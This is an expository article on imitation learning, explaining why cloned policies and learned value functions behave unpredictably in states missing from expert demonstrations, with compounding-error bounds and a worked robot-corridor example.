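# How imitation-learned policies and value functions behave in states missing from the demonstrations

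## Learning from demonstrations, and the states they leave out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person who drives a car or steers a robot arm by remote control, or an existing program that does the task well but too slowly. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a good score is hard to write without loopholes, and that trial and error can be costly or dangerous on a real machine.

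*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the field back to the late 1980s and to systems such as ALVINN, which mapped camera images directly to driving commands. A second approach, dating from 2000, tries to work out the expert's goal. The paper describes the first approach as learning how an expert solves a task and the second as learning why. In both approaches, the demonstrations contain only situations the expert encountered. For example, recordings of a good driver include hours of driving in the middle of the lane and almost nothing on getting back from the edge of the road.

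### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot has to travel the length of a corridor. Halfway along, a doorway on the right leads into a side room. An expert has driven the robot down the corridor a hundred times and never taken it through the doorway.

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the standard definition. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square the robot stands on. In each state the robot takes an *action*, which here means moving one square forward, back, left or right. The robot then enters a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is the robot's rule for acting, and it assigns a probability to every action in every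 state.

Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and here equal to 0.99, shrinks a reward by one per cent for each step of delay. The *Q-value* of an action $a$ in a state $s$ is the expected sum of these shrunken rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

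The agent has to estimate these numbers, and modern systems do this with a neural network called the *critic*. The critic is usually trained with the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the agent's next action. The critic's estimate for one state therefore depends on its estimate for the next state, even if it has no data about that next state.

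Let all rewards in the corridor world lie between −1 and +1. The best conceivable future brings +1 at every step, which adds up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, or 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The worst adds up to −100. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, an imitation method that can use exactly this range of rewards, write the two limits as

$$Q_{\min}=\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q_{\max}=\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

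These are the *boundary values*, assuming that rewards continue forever. If an episode ends, we must choose a convention for what follows, often an *absorbing state* that the agent never leaves.

A boundary value is an extreme forecast. An estimate of −100 in the side room means that the robot is expected to earn the lowest possible reward on every step, forever. If it instead earned −1 for each of ten steps there and +1 for every step after returning to the corridor, its value at the start of those ten steps would be about +81.

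### Copying the actions or inferring the aim

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, the kind that trains a program to label photographs. The state plays the part of the photograph and the expert's action is the label. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the plainest form of the objective. With $D$ for the set of recorded state-action pairs and $\theta$ for the parameters of the network, training looks for

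$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)\right]$$

A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that state-action pair, while one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A policy trained this way is called a *cloned policy*.

The average covers only recorded pairs, so it has no term for the side room. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that if an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the probability of the recordings does not depend on what the expert would have done in states it never visited. Every policy that copies the recorded actions therefore fits the recordings equally well. If the side room has ten squares, more than a million such policies (4¹⁰) differ only in what they do there.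 The network's design and the details of its training determine which one is learned.

Inverse reinforcement learning goes by way of the expert's aim. It looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is the best available, and then acts to maximise that reward. Practical methods add further terms, such as a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large rewards. Without them, the objective from which Al-Hafez and colleagues start comes down to

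$$\max_{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\right]-\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

The first part is what the expert collects under the reward $r$, and the second is the most any policy could collect. The difference is at most zero because the expert's policy is one of the candidates, and it equals zero exactly when no policy can do better than the expert. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the same condition in Q-values: an action the expert takes has a Q-value equal to the state's value, and no other action has a higher one. Some methods, such as LS-IQ, learn such Q-values directly instead of learning a separate reward.

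Inferring a reward from the demonstrations should in principle improve behaviour in new places. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it has only learned to turn right at a certain junction, it can fail at junctions the expert never visited, whereas a robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can apply that preference anywhere. But many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes all policies equally good. Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards that fit equally well can also have different best policies, which may differ only in states that never occur in the demonstrations.

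A hundred perfect runs down the corridor would fit both a reward that makes the side room a disaster and one that makes it a mild nuisance. They would not fit a reward that puts a treasure in the room, because a perfect expert would then have gone in. If we assume the expert is optimal, the runs therefore show that going in is no better than carrying on, but not how much worse it is, if at all, or what to do once inside. Inferring the preference for fast roads likewise depends on a guess about which features of a road matter, and that guess may not hold at the next junction.

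### Why a perfect expert leaves gaps

The *support* of the expert is the set of states that it visits with nonzero probability. A more skilled expert tends to have a smaller support. An expert that never drifts through the doorway doesn't show how to come back out, and ten thousand more runs of the same quality would add nothing about the side room. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that when developers adapt a pretrained robot policy to a new task, recordings of successful attempts may not show how to recover from a failed one.

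Demonstrations can also miss states inside the support by chance. If a cleaner's trolley blocks part of the corridor in 1% of runs, the probability that all hundred demonstrations lack it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Gao and colleagues report that developers adapted OpenVLA, a large pretrained robot policy, to new tasks on a Franka robot arm with between 10 and 150 demonstrations. A state that occurs in 1% of runs would be missing from all 10 demonstrations about 90% of the time, and from all 150 about 22% of the time. It would take 459 demonstrations to bring that chance below 1%.

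Individually rare states can together give an expert a substantial chance of reaching a state missing from its own demonstrations, even if it makes no mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the expert is in a given state at a fixed moment in the episode. The state is missing from $N$ demonstrations at that moment with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the chance that a new run by the same expert is in an unrecorded state. This product is small for common states, because the data almost certainly contain them, and for extremely rare states, because the expert hardly ever reaches them. It peaks when $p$ is near $1/N$. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the total over all states is at most on the order of the number of states divided by $N$. With a hundred equally likely states and a hundred demonstrations, about 37 states go unrecorded on average, and the expert's next run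 has a 37% chance of being in one of them at that moment.

The agent can reach such states in more ways than the expert can. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, name three: the policy takes an unreliable action that the data do not support, the starting position or the effect of an action varies by chance, or something outside disturbs the robot, such as wind or a person in its way. The agent's errors also lead to more errors because, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes, another mistake is more likely in a state that the demonstrator rarely visited. Good sensors help the robot respond to a deviation but do not supply the missing example, so a robot that correctly detects that it is in the side room still has no record of anyone leaving it.

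### Undemonstrated, unvisited, and merely untried

A state is *undemonstrated* if it is missing from the demonstrations, and *unvisited* if it is also missing from the learner's own training data.

In behaviour cloning from a fixed set of recordings, states missing from the demonstrations are also missing from training, because the learner does not act until training is over. Many forms of inverse reinforcement learning instead let the learner run in the environment or in a simulator during training, which is the common way to estimate the second part of the formula above, what other policies would collect. Such a learner may enter the side room thousands of times, so the critic is trained there even though the demonstrations don't include it.

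Al-Hafez and colleagues built a toy task with this structure. A point mass starts in one of four squares and has to reach a green area in the middle, while contact with a red area ends the episode. The expert always takes the shortest path and never touches the red area. A learner in training can touch it, and each time it does, the critic receives a training signal about a state that no demonstration contains. If the task also had a region that neither expert nor learner had entered, the critic would still output a value for it, but that value would be extrapolated entirely from other states.

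Sometimes the state is familiar and only the action is new. In all hundred runs, the expert stood on the square beside the doorway and went forward, so a step to the right from there is an untried action in a familiar state. Mao and colleagues observe that work on offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings that include rewards, has concentrated on untried actions and paid much less attention to states outside the data. The two problems need different remedies because the robot can reduce its risk beside the doorway by repeating the recorded action, but has no recorded action to repeat inside the room. The problems are connected, since the untried step to the right takes the robot through the doorway.

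The distinction between demonstrated and missing states is clearest when states are squares on a grid. When states are camera images or joint angles, hardly any state recurs exactly, so being missing is a matter of degree. An image of the corridor in slightly different light matches no demonstrated image exactly, but is familiar for practical purposes. An image of the side room, which has different walls and furniture, is much less like anything in the demonstrations.

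Suppose the robot is in the side room, ten steps from the corridor, with the same rewards as before (−1 for each step in the room and +1 for each step afterwards). The right action is worth about 81. A step in the wrong direction is worth about 77, because the robot has to undo it and so wastes two steps. The difference between the value of the expert's action and that of the best other action in the same state is the *action gap*. Here the gap to that wrong step is less than four points on a scale 200 points wide. A critic could therefore rank the actions wrongly even if its estimate of the room's general value were nearly right, or rank them correctly even if that estimate were off by a hundred points.

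The robot will still act in states missing from the demonstrations, because its policy assigns probabilities to the four actions even without examples. What will it do there? Will its critic's values fall to the boundary at −100 or lie somewhere in between? And does either the policy or the critic still indicate which action the expert would choose?

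## How a cloned policy drifts away from the demonstrated states

A cloned policy's actions determine its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's labels. For example, a robot that wrongly turns right beside a doorway next sees the side room. The policy's error rate on the expert's states can therefore badly understate its error rate when it acts on its own. This is usually called *compounding error*, and much of the theory concerns how fast it grows with the length of the task.

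### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task length

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on a cloned policy's extra cost that grows with the square of the number of steps. The task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. If the cloned policy picks a different action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the steps, on the states that the expert visits, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

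Now follow the learner up to its first mistake. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still among the expert's states and $\varepsilon$ still applies. Adding up the risk over the whole run, the chance that it has gone wrong by any given step is at most $T\varepsilon$. After the mistake it may be somewhere the expert never goes, and an error rate measured on the expert's states is no guide there. The argument therefore assumes the worst, namely that the learner never finds its way back and pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step. A chance of at most $T\varepsilon$ of being lost, at each of $T$ steps, gives

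$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the cloned policy and $\pi^{*}$ the expert's.

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $T$ = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the extra cost would be 0.1. How close the learner comes to 10 depends on when it makes mistakes. If it has a 10% chance of erring on the first step and never errs afterwards, its average error rate is still 0.001, but a first-step mistake affects all 100 steps, so the expected cost is exactly 10. If the risk is 0.001 at every step, the expected cost is about 4.9, because later mistakes affect fewer steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected cost to about 18.8.

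The $T^2$ comes from treating the first mistake as permanent. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which that mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it affects. If the learner could always recover within five steps, the second factor would be about 5, however long the task.

Errors can also compound in sequence prediction. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time has to use its own previous prediction. For an error rate of 0.001 and a sequence of 100 items, the formula they quote gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes were independent.

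### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to hand over control from the expert to the learner gradually, over several rounds of training. In one version, the engineer trains a separate policy for each step in order, so the policy for step 50 learns from the states that the first 49 policies produce. This requires as many policies as steps, which is impractical for a long task.

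DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed next, needs only one policy at the end. The engineer trains a cloned policy on ordinary demonstrations, then runs it and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action they would have taken there, and the engineer adds these pairs to the dataset. The engineer then trains a new policy on the whole dataset and repeats the process, finally keeping the policy that did best in validation. If an early policy enters the side room by mistake, the expert labels that state "go back", and later policies train on that example. The expert may also take the controls some of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy can reach states that later policies never will, and labeling those states is wasted effort.

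The improvement in the bound depends on a quantity that Ross and colleagues write as $u$. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. The most that this single action can add to the total cost is $u$. Their result is

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. The proof replaces the expert by the learner one step at a time. Start with a run driven entirely by the expert, then let the learner drive step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on up to $T$. Each replacement matters only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then it costs at most $u$, so $T$ replacements cost at most $uT\varepsilon$.

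This $u$ measures *recoverability*. Knowing what the expert would do helps only in states where the expert could still do something useful. If an expert in the side room can turn round and walk out, a wrong turn wastes two steps, so $u$ is 2 and the figures above give an extra cost of 0.2. If the doorway opens onto a stairwell, even the expert can't undo the fall, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 10.

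The two values of $\varepsilon$ may also differ. A policy that has to fit the corridor, the side room and every other place earlier policies reached has a harder learning problem than one that only has to fit the corridor, so its error rate may be higher. DAgger's guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, even with unlimited runs per round. Ross and colleagues nevertheless found that DAgger beat earlier methods in the video games *Super Tux Kart*, with a human expert, and *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The planner is easier to use as an expert because it can label thousands of states without fatigue.

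### A task on which every learner pays

The $T^{2}\varepsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given. Does a learner with $N$ demonstrations have to end up with an error rate that causes trouble? Ross and Bagnell's own example doesn't settle this, because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration. They therefore looked for a task that defeats every possible learner. For a finite set of $|\mathcal S|$ states, they proved that any learner has some task on which its expected shortfall in reward is at least of order

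$$\min\left\{T,\;\frac{|\mathcal S|\,T^{2}}{N}\right\}$$

The construction has one common state, a set of rare states, and a bad absorbing state. In every state except the bad one, the expert's action earns a reward of 1, and the next state is a fresh random draw. Any other action sends the learner to the bad state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Each rare state comes up with probability $1/(N+1)$ per step, which is almost exactly the frequency at which gaps in the data do the most harm. The expert may also follow a different rule at each step, so seeing a state at step 3 doesn't help the learner in the same state at step 4.

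Suppose a task has ten rare states, two actions and 100 steps, and the learner is trained on 1,000 demonstrations. At any step, the learner has about a 1% chance of being in a rare state, and the demonstrations lack that state at that step about 37% of the time. When the state is missing, the learner guesses and is wrong half the time, which gives an error rate of about 0.0018 per step. On average, it loses about 9 of the 100 points that the expert collects. Over 200 steps, it loses about 33 of 200.

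When the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning already matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so no other way of using the same recordings would improve on it by more than that factor. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that consulting the expert during $N$ practice runs, as DAgger does, brings no improvement on this task. The learner can ask about a state once it gets there, but if it departs from the expert's advice, it lands in the bad state and learns nothing further. It therefore learns most by following the expert, which yields ordinary demonstrations. This agrees with the DAgger bound, because one wrong action in this task can lose all the reward from the rest of the episode, which makes $u$ as large as $T$.

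A learner that knows where each action leads, for example from a good simulator, can partly make up for what the demonstrations leave out. It can copy the expert in recorded states and, in the others, pick actions so that its runs pass through each state and action about as often as a held-back half of the demonstrations does. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that this lowers the error's growth with the number of steps $T$ from $T^{2}$ to $T^{3/2}$, and that with three or more states no method can lower that exponent further. For a hundred steps the difference is a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

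### When the penalty disappears

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Viano, Moulin and colleagues summarise it in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), writing that the apparent advantage of consulting the expert over plain cloning vanishes when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. Cloning with log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, then does no worse over a long horizon.

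The result holds under four conditions. The learner's set of candidate policies must contain the expert's policy. Training must minimise log loss, which means choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. The set of candidate policies must not become richer as the task gets longer, which in practice means that each policy uses the same rule at every step. And the total reward of an episode must lie in a range $R$ that doesn't grow with $T$, as when the robot gets a single point for reaching the end of the corridor. If it can earn a point at every step, then $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon, though still not quadratically.

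For a deterministic expert and a finite list of deterministic candidates, the reason fits in a paragraph. Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the expert somewhere along more than a fraction $\rho$ of the expert's runs. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all $N$ recorded runs is less than $(1-\rho)^{N}$. With a million candidates and a thousand demonstrations, there is at most a 1% chance that any candidate with $\rho$ above 1.84% survives. The learner picks a survivor, so with 99% confidence it follows the expert exactly on more than 98% of runs. On the others it may lose everything, which costs at most 1.84% of $R$. The length of the run appears nowhere in this calculation. (An expert that acts partly at random needs a more careful argument, and the guarantee then improves more slowly with extra data.)

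This result is consistent with $T^{2}\varepsilon$ because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, so a longer task gives the learner more chances to err. Foster, Block and Misra fix the number of demonstrations, so a longer task also means more decisions in each demonstration, and each extra decision can expose a wrong candidate. The $T^{2}\varepsilon$ formula still holds, but $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the task grows. For example, if the learner errs once in 2% of runs, its error rate per step is 0.0002 when a run has 100 steps and 0.000002 when it has 10,000.

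The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues still holds because their task breaks two of the conditions. The expert can use a different rule at every step, so with $A$ actions there are $A^{|\mathcal S|T}$ candidate policies. The guarantee depends on the logarithm of that number, $|\mathcal S|T\log A$, which grows with $T$. Reward also accumulates at every step, so $R = T$. Multiplying this logarithm by $R$ and dividing by $N$ gives $|\mathcal S|T^{2}\log A/N$, which matches their lower bound apart from the factor $\log A$.

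The condition that the learner can represent the expert is probably the hardest of the four to meet in practice. A small network may be unable to copy a large one, and a robot's camera may not show what the human operator could see. More demonstrations then can't reduce the error rate below some floor. If that floor is 0.001 per step, they can't remove the possible cost of 10 over a hundred steps. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies a structural condition, reward-agnostic policy completeness, under which efficient algorithms can avoid quadratic compounding even though the learner cannot represent the expert.

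Viano and colleagues use the interactive expert in a new way. Their method, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's own runs and requires only that the learner can represent the expert's value function, which can be much simpler than the policy. They also prove that an important class of value-based learners can fail without such queries, even with unlimited data. In tests on standard control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of queries needed for the theoretical guarantee grows with at least the fifth power of the horizon.

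### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Everything so far relies on counting mistakes, which makes sense for a choice between left and right but not for a continuous action such as a steering angle. If the expert steers at 12.300 degrees and the learner at 12.301, a strict count treats this tiny difference as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which a learner with $n$ exact samples of the expert's rule can get its average error down to about $1/n$ but almost never matches the expert's action exactly, so its error rate by the strict count is 100%. The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster, Block and Misra still hold in this case, but they are useless because the learner leaves the expert's exact path at the first step.

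What matters instead is whether small deviations grow. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that seem as forgiving as possible: left alone, they damp any disturbance exponentially fast, and they do so under the expert's control too. Even so, there are tasks of this kind on which every sufficiently simple imitator does badly. If the best achievable error on the expert's states is $\varepsilon_n$, the error when the imitator actually runs is at least of order

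$$\min\left\{1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{M L^{2}}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the imitator's action can change with the state. Over 100 steps, $1.05^{T}$ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. In the versions of the task where $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, another hundred steps would call for about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the lower bound where it was.

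A simplified example shows how this can happen with a stable system and a sensible expert. Let $x$ be the robot's distance from the centre line of the corridor and $u$ its steering command. Robot A's next position is $0.8x+u$. Robot B's steering is reversed, so its next position is $0.8x-u$. Without steering, both return to the centre. The expert for A steers $-0.5x$ and the expert for B steers $+0.5x$, and each cuts the deviation to $0.3x at every step. But a learner that applies A's rule to robot B gets $0.8x+0.5x=1.3x$, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 27 steps.

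If every demonstration runs exactly along the centre line, $x$ is always zero and the recordings are the same for both robots. In this toy version, the learner could avoid instability by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues remove that option with a higher-dimensional construction, where doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly even on the states the expert visits. They prove that no simple policy can both copy the expert well and be guaranteed to keep the unknown system stable. A learner that knew the dynamics could rule out the destabilising policies in advance.

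The lower bound doesn't depend on how the learner was trained. It applies to behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment, and offline reinforcement learning, even when the learner knows the cost function. An imitator is "simple" here if its average action is a smooth function of the current state alone and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. A standard network that outputs one action, perhaps with fixed Gaussian noise, is simple in this sense.

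### Chunks, noise and spread-out demonstrations

This particular construction may not apply to an imitator that breaks any part of that definition. Such an imitator might change its action abruptly between neighbouring states, vary its randomness from state to state, or base its actions on something other than the current state. The last two are already common in robotics, where engineers adopted them mostly for other reasons. A diffusion policy generates an action by refining random noise, so the spread of its actions can depend on the state. With *action chunking*, the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between.

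A robot can drift less if it observes its state less often. In the toy example, suppose the learner with the wrong rule plans eight commands at a time, expecting the deviation to shrink to 0.3 of its size at each step. Its first command instead increases the deviation to 1.3 times its starting value. But because the learner expects the deviation to shrink, its planned corrections quickly become tiny, and the robot's natural damping reduces the deviation to about a third of its starting value after eight steps. A learner that reacted at every step would have multiplied the deviation by eight. Chunks of two steps would be too short, since the deviation would still be 19% above its starting value when the next plan began.

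Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on their hard system. Ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Sending random commands or no commands at all gave larger errors at first, but these errors didn't build up, and in the end both did better than every learned policy. However, the system was designed to be hard for imitation, and doing nothing would fail on most real tasks.

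Chunking relies on the system to damp errors between observations. A robot balancing on two wheels doesn't damp them, so it would fall over during a long chunk. For systems that are unstable on their own, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth, whatever kind of policy it uses. Some designers build the damping into the policy itself. In *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024), the policy plans trajectories that converge again after a disturbance.

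The remaining option is to change the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning has only limited compounding error if the expert keeps the system stable and its runs are spread widely enough around its usual path, even when the system would be unstable without the expert. One way to get this spread is to push the robot or add noise to its commands while the expert is driving, and to record how the expert responds. In the toy example, a single push to $x=1$ is enough to make the recordings differ, because the expert for robot A steers $-0.5$ and the expert for robot B steers $+0.5$. The disturbances have to be about as large as the deviations the learner will face. Pushes of a few centimetres would teach the corridor robot to return to the centre line, but the demonstrations would still not cover the side room.

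## What a cloned policy does in an unfamiliar state

The bounds on compounding error assume the worst about a policy that has left the expert's states, because training places no constraint on it there. The policy still outputs an action in the side room, and that action depends on how its network extrapolates. A policy's *default action* is the one it tends to take in unfamiliar states regardless of their details. A policy might not have one, since its network could give unrelated outputs in any two unfamiliar states. Machine-learning researchers have often expected roughly that, and have also expected the network to be highly confident in its wrong answers.

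### Falling back on the best constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more regular. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of their networks usually moved toward a constant. That constant was close to the best prediction anyone could make without seeing the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

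$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training labels, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $f$ is a single output used for every input. For a network trained with squared error to estimate people's ages from photographs, $f^{*}_{\text{constant}}$ is the average age in the training set.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, one of Amazon reviews and the rest of images (everyday objects, skin lesions, faces). They used a transformer for the reviews and convolutional networks for the images. The loss was cross-entropy, squared error or a Gaussian likelihood, for which the network outputs both a mean and a spread. They then tested each network on inputs that differed from its training data, such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, or skin images from patients in another country.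 To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant. This held fairly consistently for all three losses and both kinds of network.

On unfamiliar inputs, the Gaussian networks predicted a larger spread, as the constant solution requires. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the networks' outputs merely shrink toward zero, which would also make a classifier's probabilities more even.

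Each layer of the network multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and then adds a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the input. The proposed explanation is that, after training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and the features of training inputs mostly lie along them. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so the multiplication shrinks them, and the shrinkage compounds over the layers. If each of five layers passes on half as much of an unfamiliar input as of a familiar one, the last layer passes on about 3% as much, and the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues checked this last step by setting the features at a late layer to zero and running the rest of the network, and the output was close to the best constant.

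It is less clear why the biases should encode that constant. Kang and colleagues prove a partial result for a simplified network with two classes, labeled −1 and +1. In this network, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias reflects the overall balance of the classes only if these examples have about the same balance as the rest.

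Not all unfamiliar inputs move predictions toward the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the features became stronger than usual in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Speckled noise had a similar effect on a network that estimates age from faces, although blurring the faces produced the expected reversion. The age estimates rose with the noise, possibly because the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can therefore produce strong features, perhaps because it exaggerates something the network learned to detect.

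### Where the pattern stops

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks whose outputs keep growing outside the training range instead of settling at the average label. The networks were trained to compute $x^2$ from a single number $x$ between −3 and 3, where the average label would be 3. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight-line pieces and continues the last piece beyond the data. With a final slope of about 6, it predicts roughly $6x-9$ there, or 27 at $x=6$, where the right answer is 36. A network of GELU units, a smoother type common in transformers, gave about 1,100 at $x=200$ instead of 40,000.

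Rocha and colleagues accept both findings but say they apply in different settings. Their own finding applies to networks with low-dimensional inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (which rescale the features inside a network). High-dimensional inputs, normalisation and outputs that must be probabilities all make a constant output more likely. Normalisation doesn't seem essential, though, because Kang and colleagues saw the same weakening of features in networks without it.

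For robots, the behaviour may therefore depend largely on the sensors. A policy that takes camera images as input resembles the networks that Kang and colleagues studied. One that takes only its distance from the centre line and its speed is closer to the networks that diverge. Divergence isn't always bad. Suppose the expert steers $-0.5x$ at a distance $x$ from the centre line, and the demonstrations cover distances up to 1 on either side. A ReLU network that has learned this rule exactly will extend it, and at $x=5$ it steers −2.5, just as the expert would. But if the expert never steers harder than 1, the network will still steer −2.5 there, because the limit only takes effect beyond $x=2$ and so never appears in the demonstrations.

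Pretraining also seems to change which constant a network falls back on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For questions the model already knew something about, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For questions beyond its knowledge, they were half B and half C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved toward half B and half C as the subject became less familiar. The formula for this "blind guess" is the one above, except that the sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. A reasonable explanation is that the model can fit the familiar examples individually, so only the unfamiliar ones push it toward a common answer. If pretrained robot policies behave the same way, a robot's default would come from the demonstrations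 its pretraining prepared it for least.

### What this would mean in the corridor

All of this evidence comes from classification, regression and question answering, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues leave imitation learning to future work. Still, behaviour cloning is supervised learning with actions as labels, so we can work out what reversion would imply if it also happens in cloned policies.

With squared error, the best constant output, one that ignores the state, is the average recorded action. With cross-entropy, it is the overall frequency of each action. A policy can also use squared error to score a finite set of actions, with a target of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. Bo and Ghassami (2026) note in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* that the ideal scores are then also action probabilities, so the best constant scores are again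 the overall frequencies. With a Gaussian likelihood, the best constant output is a Gaussian with the mean and spread of all the recorded actions. If the expert's steering varies by about 1 degree in any one state but by 10 degrees over all the recordings, a robot that samples its steering would vary it ten times as much in an unfamiliar place. A robot that uses only the predicted mean would steer smoothly, with no outward sign of trouble.

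Suppose the expert in the corridor went forward 80% of the time, left 8%, right 8% and back 4%. The robot has strayed through the doorway and faces into the side room, so it has to step back to get out. If its policy has fully reverted to the expert's overall action frequencies, it steps back 4% of the time and forward 80%.

Suppose the room is one square wide and three deep, and a robot that moves into a wall stays where it is. From the far end, the robot takes 25 steps on average to move one square back toward the door. Getting from the middle square to the one by the door takes 525 steps on average, because the robot is twenty times as likely to go forward as back and keeps returning to the far wall. Getting from the square by the door into the corridor takes an average of 10,525 steps, compared with 12 for a robot that picks among the four actions at random. A robot that always takes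 its most probable action, as many deployed policies do, never leaves the room.

The expert mostly went forward in the corridor, where that is usually right, but this makes going forward a poor default in the unfamiliar state. A default action is cautious only if the expert's most common action happens to be harmless in the robot's current state. A car that keeps rolling straight for a second or two may do little damage on an empty road, but doing so at the edge of a loading dock would be disastrous.

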